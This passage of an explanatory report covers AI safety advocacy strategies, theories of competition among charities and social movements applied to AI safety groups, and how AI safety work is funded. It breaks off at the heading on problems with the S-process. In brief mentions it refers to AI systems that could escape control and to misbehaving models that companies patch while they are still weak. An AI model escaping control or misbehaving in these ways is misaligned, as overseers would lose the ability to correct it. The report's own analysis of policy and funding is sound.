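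Britain can also do little alone, because most of the leading companies are American. In the United States, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices by May 2026, with little more than one full-time employee. By September there were bills to ban superintelligence in both countries, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that the American push came from progressive Democrats and Senator Bernie Sanders. Its supporters therefore still have to win over Republicans and more moderate Democrats.

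### Building public demand for a pause or treaty

PauseAI, the Future of Life Institute and MIRI hope that voters will make politicians act. For this to work, protests, open letters or books have to alarm people enough to influence how they vote. Legislators in the leading countries then have to respond, and the United States and China have to agree on a halt and each be able to check that the other is keeping to it.

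The public is already worried about AI, but in a 2023 YouGov poll cited by Dickens, it ranked only sixth among the threats to human survival that concerned people most. Protests are meant to raise that ranking. Dickens found good evidence that large peaceful protests increase public support or change how people vote, but the best studies covered nationwide movements, and protests against AI are small. The evidence on disruptive protests, such as Stop AI's blockades of company offices, is ambiguous. PauseAI US also gets its supporters to write to Congress, and in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* Dickens suggests this may be the most useful thing it does.

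Open letters show how many people support a proposal. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised one calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, and 50,000 people soon signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Each new letter probably influences politicians less than the one before, since they already know that many experts and voters are worried.

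The international part of the plan is the most doubtful. Dickens thought that campaigning directly for a treaty might be one of the best projects, but didn't know how to do it and so left it off the list of top ideas. MIRI has collected statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures that show a willingness to discuss AI governance since at least 2017, but not necessarily a willingness to stop.

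Campaigners also disagree about how long a halt should last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on behalf of MIRI's governance team, proposes a halt until development can go ahead without catastrophic risks. People could keep using today's safe AI systems in the meantime. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for a 2025 scenario in which AI development ends badly, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its researchers think people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

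Campaigns can also increase the risk. Warnings that AI will be enormously powerful have encouraged some people to start AI companies and others to call for a race with China. Dickens therefore advises campaigners to stress that AI is dangerous whoever builds it, and to spend less time on how important it will be.

### How MIRI changed its theory of change

MIRI has changed its mind about how to reduce risk several times, as its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, recounts in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky soon decided this was wrong, and from about 2003 MIRI worked on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that are safe for people. It focused on mathematical theory from 2013 and on more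 practical engineering from 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, now its president, wrote that the engineering effort had "largely failed".

Under that theory of change, MIRI or someone else had to solve alignment, and developers had to use the solution before anyone built an AI system that could escape control. In 2023 MIRI prioritised a different theory, in which governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it much better.

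Bourgon gives two reasons why MIRI chose policy work. First, MIRI had lost hope of a technical solution in time. Some of its staff found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they had expected, and a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023 gave a median estimate of nine years until human-level AI. Second, people were listening to warnings about AI. An article by Yudkowsky was the most-read page on *Time* magazine's site for a week, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement on the risk of extinction. At a Senate forum, the majority leader began by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday was. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but MIRI chose it because every other plan looked worse.

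One MIRI colleague disagreed in a note added to the announcement, arguing that MIRI's real strength was research. They expected more over the next one to three years from influencing decision-makers at AI companies than from regulation. A reader predicted that MIRI would win little political influence but would succeed in putting people off technical research.

MIRI also decided to be blunt. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* accepts that some people will ignore MIRI or stop inviting it to meetings, but holds that only the full message can justify the drastic measures MIRI wants. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares presented that message in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI (2025) says that several members of Congress found the book valuable, but that it does not know how much of this will turn into action. MIRI's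 governance team also drafted an international agreement, and Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons.

MIRI has since broadened its approach by starting a daily news service in 2026 that covers jobs, privacy and robots as well as extinction risk. It hopes that readers who come for the other subjects will also read about extinction (*Announcing: AI StopWatch*, 2026). When Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, MIRI asked its supporters to urge their representatives to back an international halt.

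MIRI also took a financial risk by changing strategy, because donors who had paid for mathematical research might not pay for public outreach. Its first fundraiser in six years brought in $3.4 million, including matching funds, against a target of $6 million. Then the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). MIRI had planned to spend about $8 million in 2026, with $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, most of it on governance. It still supports a small amount of alignment research.

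### What Dickens found neglected

Dickens spent three months on the review for Rethink Priorities and has no background in policy. Dickens, who has donated to PauseAI US, argues from the belief that a moratorium on frontier AI would be the best outcome, but says that none of the top recommendations depends on that belief. Dickens decided at the start not to look for promising technical projects, so the review is better at comparing types of advocacy than at showing that advocacy beats research.

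Two of Dickens's four top recommendations are to talk to policymakers about the risk of extinction and to write legislation that would reduce it. The other two concern the treatment of animals. Dickens found seven organisations talking to policymakers about extinction, some with one full-time person or less doing this work. Dickens listed three organisations that draft bills, including the Center for AI Policy, which had mostly closed.

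Dickens cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn data, of three governance researchers for every advocate. Rethink Priorities adds in its summary of the review that work on getting safety ideas adopted received less than 10% as much money as research. Both figures are rough, and Dickens did not seriously try to measure the spending. They are also probably out of date, since MIRI has roughly tripled its reserves, ControlAI has expanded abroad and super PACs now spend heavily in support of AI safety.

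### The assumptions that divide the field

People who expect dangerous AI soon tend to favour advocacy over research. Dickens put the chance of transformative AI (AI that radically changes society) within five years at between 25% and 75%, and argued that most existing safety work would take at least two decades to produce benefits. But treaties also take time. Friends of the Earth needed three and a half years to get Britain's Climate Change Act passed, even though it had a coalition of more than 100 organisations and most politicians already accepted the problem. If dangerous AI is only two or three years away, the only useful measures may be those that governments or companies can adopt immediately.

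The groups also differ over whether researchers can solve alignment in time. MIRI thinks they almost certainly cannot without a halt. Some people at the companies are nearly as pessimistic about the current state of the research. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. A person can also want a pause without sharing MIRI's near-certainty. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens puts the risk at about 50% and calls a pause a bad plan, but less bad than the others.

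Lobbyists for disclosure need companies to care about being exposed, but do not have to trust them completely. ControlAI trusts companies much less and wants developers to prove that a system is safe before running it. Hubinger believes that Anthropic is trying its best, but Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the company, said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

Organisations also disagree about how much politicians will accept. ControlAI's experience suggests that politicians will listen to talk of extinction. A 2026 open letter by staff at the leading AI companies is evidence for a gentler approach. According to MIRI, more than a thousand employees called for a potential slowdown. TheZvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, attributes the letter's wide support partly to the fact that it did not demand a slowdown now or describe the full danger. It called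 for groundwork that would make a slowdown possible later.

Some campaigners hope that a disaster will change what politicians accept. ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act without waiting for another warning. Dickens argues that waiting may fail because companies can usually fix a misbehaving model while it is still weak enough to control. People may therefore conclude from each incident that such problems are fixable, until one occurs that companies cannot fix.

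### Which strategies fit together

Incremental laws can help people who want a halt, because reports and whistleblowers supply campaigners with evidence, and monitoring chips would make a halt easier to enforce. Evaluators also help campaigners. A critic of ControlAI found only one MP speaking about superintelligence, and that MP had talked at length about Apollo Research's experiments. A pause would give the Alignment Research Center and LawZero more time.

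Many of these groups could also support preparing for a halt. If governments will not impose a moratorium, MIRI wants them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects. A governance researcher who favours radical optionality could want an off switch too, while hoping nobody ever uses it.

The groups cannot all be right about whether small measures are enough. MIRI's governance team compared four ways the world might handle AI and concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. If the team is right, a disclosure law is useful only as a step towards a halt, and it does harm if it convinces legislators that they have dealt with the problem. If Holden Karnofsky is right that each modest safeguard lowers the risk a little, campaigners who dismiss such safeguards are giving up that reduction for a treaty that may never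 be agreed.

MIRI's disagreement with Anthropic is sharper. The two could support the same treaty, since Anthropic wants the world to have the option of a pause. But until there is one, Anthropic expects to make the world safer by training frontier models, while MIRI thinks this work brings the disaster closer.

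## Why organisations with a common goal compete or cooperate

Disagreement about strategy is only one source of conflict. Economists and sociologists have studied why groups with similar goals compete or cooperate in older causes, such as famine relief and American civil rights. Their theories suggest what to expect among AI safety organisations.

### Why charities spend so much on fundraising

In the 1970s, American charities faced complaints that they spent too much of their income on raising more of it. Rose-Ackerman (1982), in *Charitable Giving and "Excessive" Fundraising*, showed that competition could cause such spending even if every charity was honest and every donor disliked the expense. In her model, each charity has a fixed ideology, represented as a position on a line, and donors prefer charities close to their own position. They learn that a charity exists only when it sends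 them a brochure. Each charity writes first to the people likely to give most and then works down the list, so the average gift falls as the mailing grows.

As a hypothetical example, if a charity's brochure costs $2 and brings in $10 on average, the charity spends 20% of its income on fundraising. If new charities then write to the same people and the average drops to $4, that share rises to 50%.

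Each new charity counts the gifts it expects to receive and ignores that many of them would have gone to another charity. Rose-Ackerman compares this to a driver who joins a crowded road without considering the delay to everyone else. If anyone can start a charity, people keep doing so until the last one to enter spends almost all its donations on fundraising. Competition that drives profits to zero is efficient in an ordinary market, but among charities it means that fundraising has used up the money for services.

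Donors who dislike high fundraising costs will still support a newcomer whose views suit them better, because they also care about ideology. Their dislike of these costs can even make competition between charities less stable. A charity that loses donations spends a larger share of its income on fundraising, which puts off more donors, while a large charity spends a smaller share, which attracts donors and helps it grow.

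Fundraising can still be worthwhile for a donor when it brings in money that other people would have spent on themselves or given to a charity the donor dislikes. It is wasteful when it only moves money between charities the donor likes equally.

A joint appeal, such as that of the American charity United Way, saves money by sending one brochure on behalf of many charities. But donors then have to support a package, and charities with unusual views may receive nothing. Rose-Ackerman cautiously accepted joint appeals as a compromise, as long as donors could still give to charities outside them.

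She also called free entry an extreme assumption. Few people can found a charity, and donors tend to stay loyal to the ones they know. Both points apply to AI safety, where a group that depends on a few large funders also raises money through proposals instead of brochures. The worst outcome is therefore unlikely, but the founder of a new group still has little reason to consider how much funding its grants take from other groups.

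### When charities can keep a truce

Charities could avoid some of this waste by agreeing to limit their fundraising, but such agreements often fail. In December 1984, during the Ethiopian famine, the aid charity World Vision broke an understanding with the Australian Council of Churches by running a television appeal that competed with the council's Christmas collection. A few years later World Vision was the largest voluntary agency in Australia.

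*Brothers in alms?* (Aldashev, Marini and Verdier, 2014) tells this story and offers a theory of when a truce will last. In the model, each charity's founder divides a fixed amount of time between fundraising and the charity's project. The founder wants that project to achieve as much as possible, but gets no satisfaction from the same good done by another charity. One charity's appeals can take donors from the others, or help them raise money by making people care more about the cause.

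In the model, a truce between charities is hardest to maintain when their appeals help each other. Each charity then does best by letting the others run the appeals, so an agreement to share the work falls apart. When appeals take donors from other charities, a charity has more reason to stay in the truce, because leaving would provoke its rivals into raising more money themselves.

A charity's incentive to leave an agreement depends on what the remaining members do. If the whole agreement collapses when one charity leaves, nobody gains by leaving. If the others continue to hold back, the charity that left benefits. A strong norm of keeping agreements can therefore make it more tempting to break one.

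Aldashev and colleagues' formulas for four charities show how close the decision can be. In the table below, an hour of fundraising by one charity reduces donations to each of the others by a tenth of what it brings in under mild rivalry, and by a quarter under strong rivalry. The numbers are the output of each charity's project, in arbitrary units.

| | Mild rivalry | Strong rivalry |
|---|---|---|
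| All four keep the truce | 0.175 | 0.063 |
| One leaves: output of the deserter | 0.176 | 0.058 |
| One leaves: output of each remaining member | 0.172 | 0.048 |
| No truce at all | 0.170 | 0.040 |

A charity gains slightly by leaving a truce that the other three will keep if rivalry is mild, but loses if rivalry is strong. Leaving becomes a loss once an hour of fundraising costs each rival a little under a fifth of what that hour brings in. A truce is also worth more under strong rivalry, because without one the charities would spend 80% of their time on fundraising, compared with 50% under the truce.

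This fits the joint appeals that British and Dutch charities run during humanitarian emergencies, when donors see the charities as more or less interchangeable. World Vision's desertion also happened during an emergency. The paper's explanation is that fundraisers in the 1980s could not yet target donors precisely. That may be right, but a few examples are not enough to test the theory, because it can explain both outcomes after the fact.

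Two AI safety groups that want the same grant may find it easier to keep an agreement than two groups that would both benefit from a campaign to teach the public about AI risk. In the second case, each group would like the other to pay for the campaign.

### A contest for a fixed pool of money

A simple contest model shows how much effort competition can use up, and how that amount changes when organisations care about each other's success. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates for AI safety.

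Suppose *n* identical organisations compete for a fixed pool of *D* dollars. Each spends money on proposals and meetings with funders, and its share of the pool equals its share of all such spending. If one organisation spends *x* and all of them together spend *X*, its net gain is

*D* · *x*/*X* − *x*.

One more dollar of effort increases its winnings by *D*(*X* − *x*)/*X*², so it keeps spending until this equals one dollar. Because the organisations are identical, *X* = *nx*, and each of them spends

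*x* = *D*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

If four organisations compete for a pool of $10 million, each spends $10 million × 3/16, or $1.875 million, for a total of $7.5 million. Each wins $2.5 million but is only $625,000 better off after its spending. Two organisations would spend $5 million in total and ten would spend $9 million, so the waste approaches the whole pool as more enter, much as in Rose-Ackerman's model.

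Organisations with a common goal should not be indifferent to who gets the rest of the money. Let each value a dollar won by a rival at a fraction α of a dollar it wins itself. It then loses only 1 − α when a dollar goes to someone else, and each organisation spends

*x* = (1 − α) · *D*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

If α is 0.8, each of the four spends $375,000 and the total falls from $7.5 million to $1.5 million.

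An α near zero could mean that an organisation's leaders are selfish, or that they are completely devoted to the common goal but think the other groups' work is useless. If they thought that work was harmful, α would be negative. MIRI's staff, for instance, would presumably put a negative value on a dollar that helped a company train a more capable model. Sincere disagreement about strategy can therefore waste more money than selfishness does. At α = −0.2, the four groups would spend $9 million. Below −1/3, they would spend more than the entire pool, because they would be paying partly to keep the money away from each other.

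Nobody can observe α directly, but a survey could ask leaders who they would give their organisation's next grant to if they had to give it away, and how much of its value they think would be lost.

The model leaves out several things that make real competition less wasteful. The pool may grow, since a group that finds a new donor may help the others. Writing a proposal can improve a plan and help the funder choose the better project, so some of the $7.5 million buys something useful. The funder in the model rewards effort without exercising any judgement. A funder who knew the applicants well could ignore their salesmanship, which would give them less reason to spend money on it.

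### Competition and cooperation in social movements

Campaigners want supporters and influence as well as money. *Social Movement Industries* (Zald and McCarthy, 1979) treats the groups in a social movement like the firms in an industry. These groups pursue similar goals and depend on many of the same supporters. The paper proposes 14 hypotheses about when they fight or work together, supported by examples rather than systematic data.

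They expected conflict to increase when money became scarce. For example, the civil rights organisation NAACP and its legal fund separated in 1957, under pressure from the tax authorities, so that gifts to the fund would remain tax-deductible. Donors kept confusing the two for 22 years. Then, as money for civil rights groups declined, the NAACP tried to stop the fund from using the NAACP's initials in fundraising appeals.

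When money is plentiful, groups can move into each other's areas without much trouble. In the early 1970s the American Civil Liberties Union, which had mainly defended free speech, began to campaign against the Vietnam War and for abortion rights. It gained tens of thousands of members and had little open conflict with the groups already working on those issues. But when the union later defended the right of Nazis to march in Skokie, Illinois, many of the new members did not renew.

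Zald and McCarthy thought that differences in skills helped groups to cooperate, while differences in aims and tactics divided them. During the Freedom Rides against segregation on buses, activists from the civil rights group CORE got themselves arrested and the NAACP provided lawyers, and neither group could easily have done the other's job. But the further apart two groups are on how much change they want and how to get it, the more bitter their conflict becomes, at least if they appeal to the same audience. In *Niche Activism*, Levitsky (2007) goes further and argues that specialisation can create a movement's shared identity instead of weakening it.

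Outside threats can bring together groups with very different aims. When the University of California restricted political organising at Berkeley in 1964, campus Republicans joined left-wing students to oppose the restrictions. A strong and clearly defined opponent should similarly unite the groups within a movement. Shared board members and supporters also encourage cooperation, because they carry information between groups and dislike seeing them fight.

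Funders can encourage conflict by choosing one proposal out of many, or cooperation by giving grants to coalitions. Some funders would like groups to merge, which looks efficient from outside, but mergers are rare, partly because leaders want their own organisations to survive. Zald and McCarthy thought the rarity of mergers was not always bad for the movement, since separate groups can try different tactics and are harder for the authorities to suppress.

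Splits do not have to end in hostility. Friends of the Earth began when some leaders of the Sierra Club, an older environmental group, left after losing several arguments about tactics. The Sierra Club lent the new group its mailing list, and the two later worked together. Supporters could belong to both, so the Sierra Club lost less from the split. The Black Muslims, however, demanded exclusive loyalty, and the conflict became murderous when Malcolm X left them.

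### How competition can change the work itself

Competition for contracts can also affect how an organisation does its work and what it is willing to say in public. In *The NGO Scramble*, Cooley and Ron (2002) attribute much of the dysfunctional behaviour of the aid organisations they studied to market pressures rather than bad motives.

Donors often give aid organisations contracts that last a year or less, and in war relief three to six months is normal. An organisation that has hired staff and rented offices can recover the cost only by winning another contract, so it has little reason to report that a project is failing. If other organisations are ready to take over, it also has little power to demand better behaviour from the people it deals with locally, because they can play one organisation off against another.

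After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, more than 200 relief organisations came to the refugee camps around Goma, in what was then Zaire, and competed for over $1 billion in contracts. Militants suspected of war crimes were diverting some of the aid. Cooley and Ron drew on 35 discussions with staff of one respected charity, given the pseudonym Refugee Help. Its Goma contracts at one point paid for 13% of its headquarters costs, and a former camp manager recalled that visitors from headquarters mostly asked about contracts. The charity had strong ethical commitments, but competition discouraged it from protesting forcefully about the diverted aid.

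The same pressures made it harder for aid organisations in Kyrgyzstan to work together. Contractors for three donors each spent about six months drafting their own plan for the country's pension system, although one of the officials involved thought they should have pooled their efforts. The study found only one reform project, among dozens, that a contractor had voluntarily ended because local authorities were not cooperating.

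Cooley and Ron accept that these cases cannot show how common such behaviour is. The organisations in Goma also had a good reason to stay, because the refugees needed food, so we cannot attribute their restraint to contracts alone. Still, the staff's own accounts strongly suggest that money had some influence.

In AI safety, the closest parallel is probably an evaluator's access to a company's unreleased models. If several evaluators want that access, the company can choose the one that causes it the least trouble. Evaluators could resist this by agreeing on minimum terms, but the company would then need to find only one evaluator willing to break the agreement.

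### The unilateralist's curse

Organisations can also harm a common cause without competing for anything. Sometimes any one of them can take a step that affects all the others, such as publishing a dangerous research finding. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that if each acts on its own judgement, such steps happen more often than they should, even if all of them are purely altruistic.

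Suppose five organisations have the finding and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it should publish. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one publishes. With 20 organisations, that chance rises to 88%. If the five followed a majority vote instead, the finding would be published only if at least three were wrong, and the chance of that is less than 1%.

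When any of several organisations could act alone, the one that goes ahead is often the one that has most overestimated the benefits. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. The same problem applies to founding a frontier AI company to make AI safer. Even if a hundred people consider it and decide that it would do harm, one optimist with enough money can still go ahead.

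Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in such situations. Group members could share their evidence and arguments before deciding, or they could vote. Someone who cannot consult the others could demand stronger evidence than usual before acting, because others have probably had the same chance and declined it.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, takes the opposite view and observes that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop someone else from doing something. Too much caution is also a problem. If publication would do good, and each of the five has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing it, giving each of them a veto would block it 41% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a majority vote. It therefore makes sense to consult others, but not to wait until nobody objects.

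These calculations also depend on the organisations making independent mistakes. People who read the same forums and take advice from the same friends may make the same mistakes. In that case, having more organisations adds less danger, and a vote among them gives less protection.

### The radical flank effect

Groups that act alone can also change what people think of the rest of their movement. A movement's more extreme groups can raise or lower support for its moderate ones, which is called the radical flank effect. Zald and McCarthy noted that authorities would rather deal with groups that demand less, so radicals may help moderates get meetings and then accuse them of selling out.

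*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments on how a radical group affects public support for a moderate group in the same movement. One experiment was about animal rights and the other about climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants all read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of another group in the movement. The researchers varied how radical the other group's aims and tactics were.

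Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as violence or the destruction of property. Radical aims did not have this effect. The moderate group seemed less radical by comparison, so people identified with it more. However, participants were reacting to short descriptions that clearly distinguished the two groups, and people who half-hear a news report about a protest may not make that distinction.

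Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues found some support outside the laboratory in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). They surveyed the same people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted a major motorway. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Something else could have caused both changes, since the researchers did not control who heard about the protest.

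But in *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff reported six experiments in which extreme protests reduced support for the movements that used them. This is compatible with the 2022 result, because moderates can gain from a contrast with radicals while the cause as a whole becomes less popular. Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do contemporaneous armed challenges affect the outcomes of mass nonviolent campaigns?*, examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. They found no overall benefit from having an armed movement alongside, and fewer people took part in campaigns that had one. Armed struggle is very different from blocking a motorway, but the study measured whether campaigns succeeded, which matters more than survey responses.

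People in the field disagree about whether pause campaigners help moderate AI safety groups. The experiments offer limited support for the claim, because the benefit to moderate groups came from radical tactics, and PauseAI uses peaceful methods to pursue a radical aim. Stop AI's blockades of company offices are closer to what the researchers tested.

### Predictions for AI safety organisations

Each of these theories has consequences that one could check in the field.

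1. **Money per organisation should matter more than total money.** Zald and McCarthy's theory implies less conflict when funding grows, but Rose-Ackerman's implies that new groups will appear and compete for it. Open quarrels between similar groups should therefore become more common when a smaller proportion of applications succeed, even if total funding is rising.

2. **The form of a grant should affect behaviour.** The same organisations should share more plans and results when a funder supports a joint project than when it picks one winner. If they behave in the same way under both arrangements, personal ties or shared beliefs probably matter more than money.

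3. **Groups with different skills should cooperate more than close substitutes.** An evaluator and a lobbying group that want similar laws should find it easier to work together than two evaluators that want access to the same model.

4. **A strong opponent should unite the field, but only for a while.** Safety groups should form broader alliances when an industry super PAC such as Leading the Future is spending heavily, and these should weaken as the threat recedes. An alliance that lasts much longer probably rests on something besides a common enemy.

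5. **More money should not end disputes about whether someone's work is harmful.** Groups that give each other's work a negative α should keep criticising each other even when all of them are well funded. If MIRI's criticism of frontier AI companies faded as its own finances improved, that would suggest that competition for resources had been part of the reason for it.

6. **Evaluators that can easily be replaced should criticise less.** Their public reports should be milder when a company controls their access and has other evaluators to choose from. A fair test would compare reports on similar problems, since a mild report may simply mean that there was little to criticise.

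7. **The largest organisations should pay more than their share of joint campaigns.** Zald and McCarthy expected this of a movement's dominant group. Smaller groups benefit from public awareness whether or not they pay for it, so agreements to split the cost evenly should often break down.

8. **Disruptive protests should help moderate groups mainly among people who can tell the groups apart.** Surveys before and after a protest could measure support for a moderate group and for AI regulation separately. If both fell, the protest would have harmed the moderates as well as the cause.

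## Who funds AI safety work and how grants are decided

MIRI, METR, ControlAI and most other nonprofits in the field depend on donations, and a few very rich people supply most of the money. The largest donors are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose foundation, Good Ventures, gives on the advice of Coefficient Giving. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Longview Philanthropy mainly advises other wealthy donors, and Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that invests and makes grants. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, began funding AI safety work in 2026.

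The figures below are estimates from mid-2026, in millions of dollars, and most of them rest on public grant lists and announcements.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 2 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | 8 |
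| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 554 | 1,793 | 109 |

The totals count some money twice. If Coefficient gives a dollar to BlueDot, which trains newcomers and now makes small grants, that dollar may be counted again when BlueDot passes it on. Some entries are little better than guesses. Longview's figure for 2026 assumes that the second half of the year will match the first. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes, and the $250 million is a guess at how much will go to AI safety and related work such as cybersecurity. The Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund each have only one yearly figure, so the table repeats it. Not all of SFF's money goes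 to AI, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share at 86%.

Coefficient Giving publishes lower numbers for a narrower category. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and training, with more than $1 billion on track for 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Some of the new grants are very large for this field. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, received $160 million, and Redwood Research is due more than $70 million over two years.

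### How much comes from one funder

On these estimates, Coefficient supplied 72% of the listed money in 2025 and will supply 56% in 2026. Todd (2024), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, estimated that over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures. The table overstates Coefficient's share in both years because it leaves out several donors, including the Future of Life Institute and the Navigation Fund, so these figures don't establish that the share rose to 72% and then fell.

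The fall in Coefficient's share in 2026 also depends on the two least certain numbers. If Longview again directed only $60 million and the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing, its share would be 80%.

Another of Coefficient's comparisons points to a lower share. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion a year, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, and $168 million would be 22% to 37% of that. The $168 million may exclude policy grants, which would explain part of the gap. The share can't be estimated much more precisely than roughly half, perhaps a good deal more.

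Individual organisations can depend more on a single funder. Todd wrote that groups eligible for Good Ventures' money often got 80% of their funding from it, and called this an extreme degree of centralisation.

### Grants by professional staff and donor advisers

At Coefficient, a grant can begin in several ways. An organisation may answer a public call for proposals or ask for a renewal, or a member of staff may decide that some project ought to exist and look for a person to run it. The later steps are roughly these:

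1. An investigator reads the plan, talks to the applicant and asks others about the work.
2. The investigator often changes the plan, for example by suggesting a larger budget, an extra hire or a second payment that depends on results.
3. The investigator writes a recommendation. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one other person.
4. Good Ventures pays, or Coefficient offers the project to another donor.

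Funders can decide very quickly. Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation, for an institute he is setting up to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Funding can also start small. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student side project that became the training programme MATS.

A donor adviser does much of the same investigation but does not control the money. Longview finds out what a philanthropist cares about, designs a giving strategy and recommends grants, and the philanthropist decides. It also runs a few funds for donors who would rather let Longview choose. Coefficient's influence extends beyond Good Ventures' budget because it also advises more than 20 other donors on AI safety. It offers this service to anyone who plans to give at least $250,000 a year.

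### Grants by independent regrantors

Manifund, founded in 2023, gives individuals called regrantors a budget of other people's donations, and each of them can make grants without a committee. Proposals and decisions are public. A regrantor can commit money to a project immediately, and the applicant may receive it within days. Longterm Wiki, a weak source, puts the budgets at $50,000 to $400,000 each.

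Manifund made 234 grants in 2025 for about $6 million, or some $26,000 each, while Coefficient's 226 public grants averaged about $1.8 million. A large funder can hardly justify spending a week investigating a $26,000 request, but someone who already knows the applicant may be able to decide faster.

Regranting is vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse, because a project needs only one regrantor who likes it to be funded. This hardly matters when the grant covers a few months of a researcher's salary, but it would matter more for a publicity stunt that could embarrass the whole field.

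### The S-process

SFF uses a more unusual method called the S-process, short for "simulation process" (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Each evaluator states how valuable each further dollar to each applicant would be. These values can fall as an applicant gets more money but cannot rise. A program then lets the evaluators take turns allocating money to wherever they think it would do the most good. The funder similarly judges how valuable it is to let each evaluator direct the first million dollars, the second, and so on.

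Suppose a funder has $600,000 and trusts two evaluators, Ana and Ben, equally, so each allocates $300,000. A research group, a campaign and a training programme have each asked for $300,000. For each applicant, Ana and Ben score how much good the first, second and third $100,000 would do.

| Applicant | Ana's scores | Ben's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Research group | 10, 9, 8 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Campaign | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 8, 3 |
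| Training programme | 7, 6, 5 | 7, 6, 5 |

They take turns to give $100,000:

1. Ana gives to the research group, which she scores at 10.
2. Ben gives to the campaign, at 9.
3. Ana gives to the research group again, because its second $100,000 scores 9 and the training programme's first scores only 7.
4. Ben gives to the campaign again, at 8 against 7.
5. Ana gives to the research group a third time, also at 8 against 7.
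6. Ben now scores more money for the campaign at only 3, so he gives to the training programme, at 7.

The research group receives $300,000, the campaign $200,000 and the training programme $100,000. If the funder had averaged the scores instead, the research group and the training programme would each have scored 7, 6 and 5, and the campaign 4.5, 4 and 1.5. The first two would have received $300,000 each and the campaign nothing. By design, SFF's system of taking turns helps an applicant that one evaluator loves and another thinks is worthless, and hurts one that both quite like.

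The same pattern appears in real grants. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommendations from 12 evaluators, divided into three groups with different themes. The group meant to focus on freedom recommended $1,561,000 for MIRI, while the main group recommended $46,000. MIRI's chief executive and president were in the main group. Evaluators declare conflicts of interest, and the others vote on whether they should stand aside. SFF also added an artificial evaluator that used the average of everyone's scores. It gave FAR.AI $676,000, while the three human groups together had recommended $243,000.

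Tallinn offered about $9.7 million of that round as matching pledges, which an organisation receives only if it raises money from other donors. This gave organisations a financial incentive to depend less on him.

### What goes wrong in the S-process

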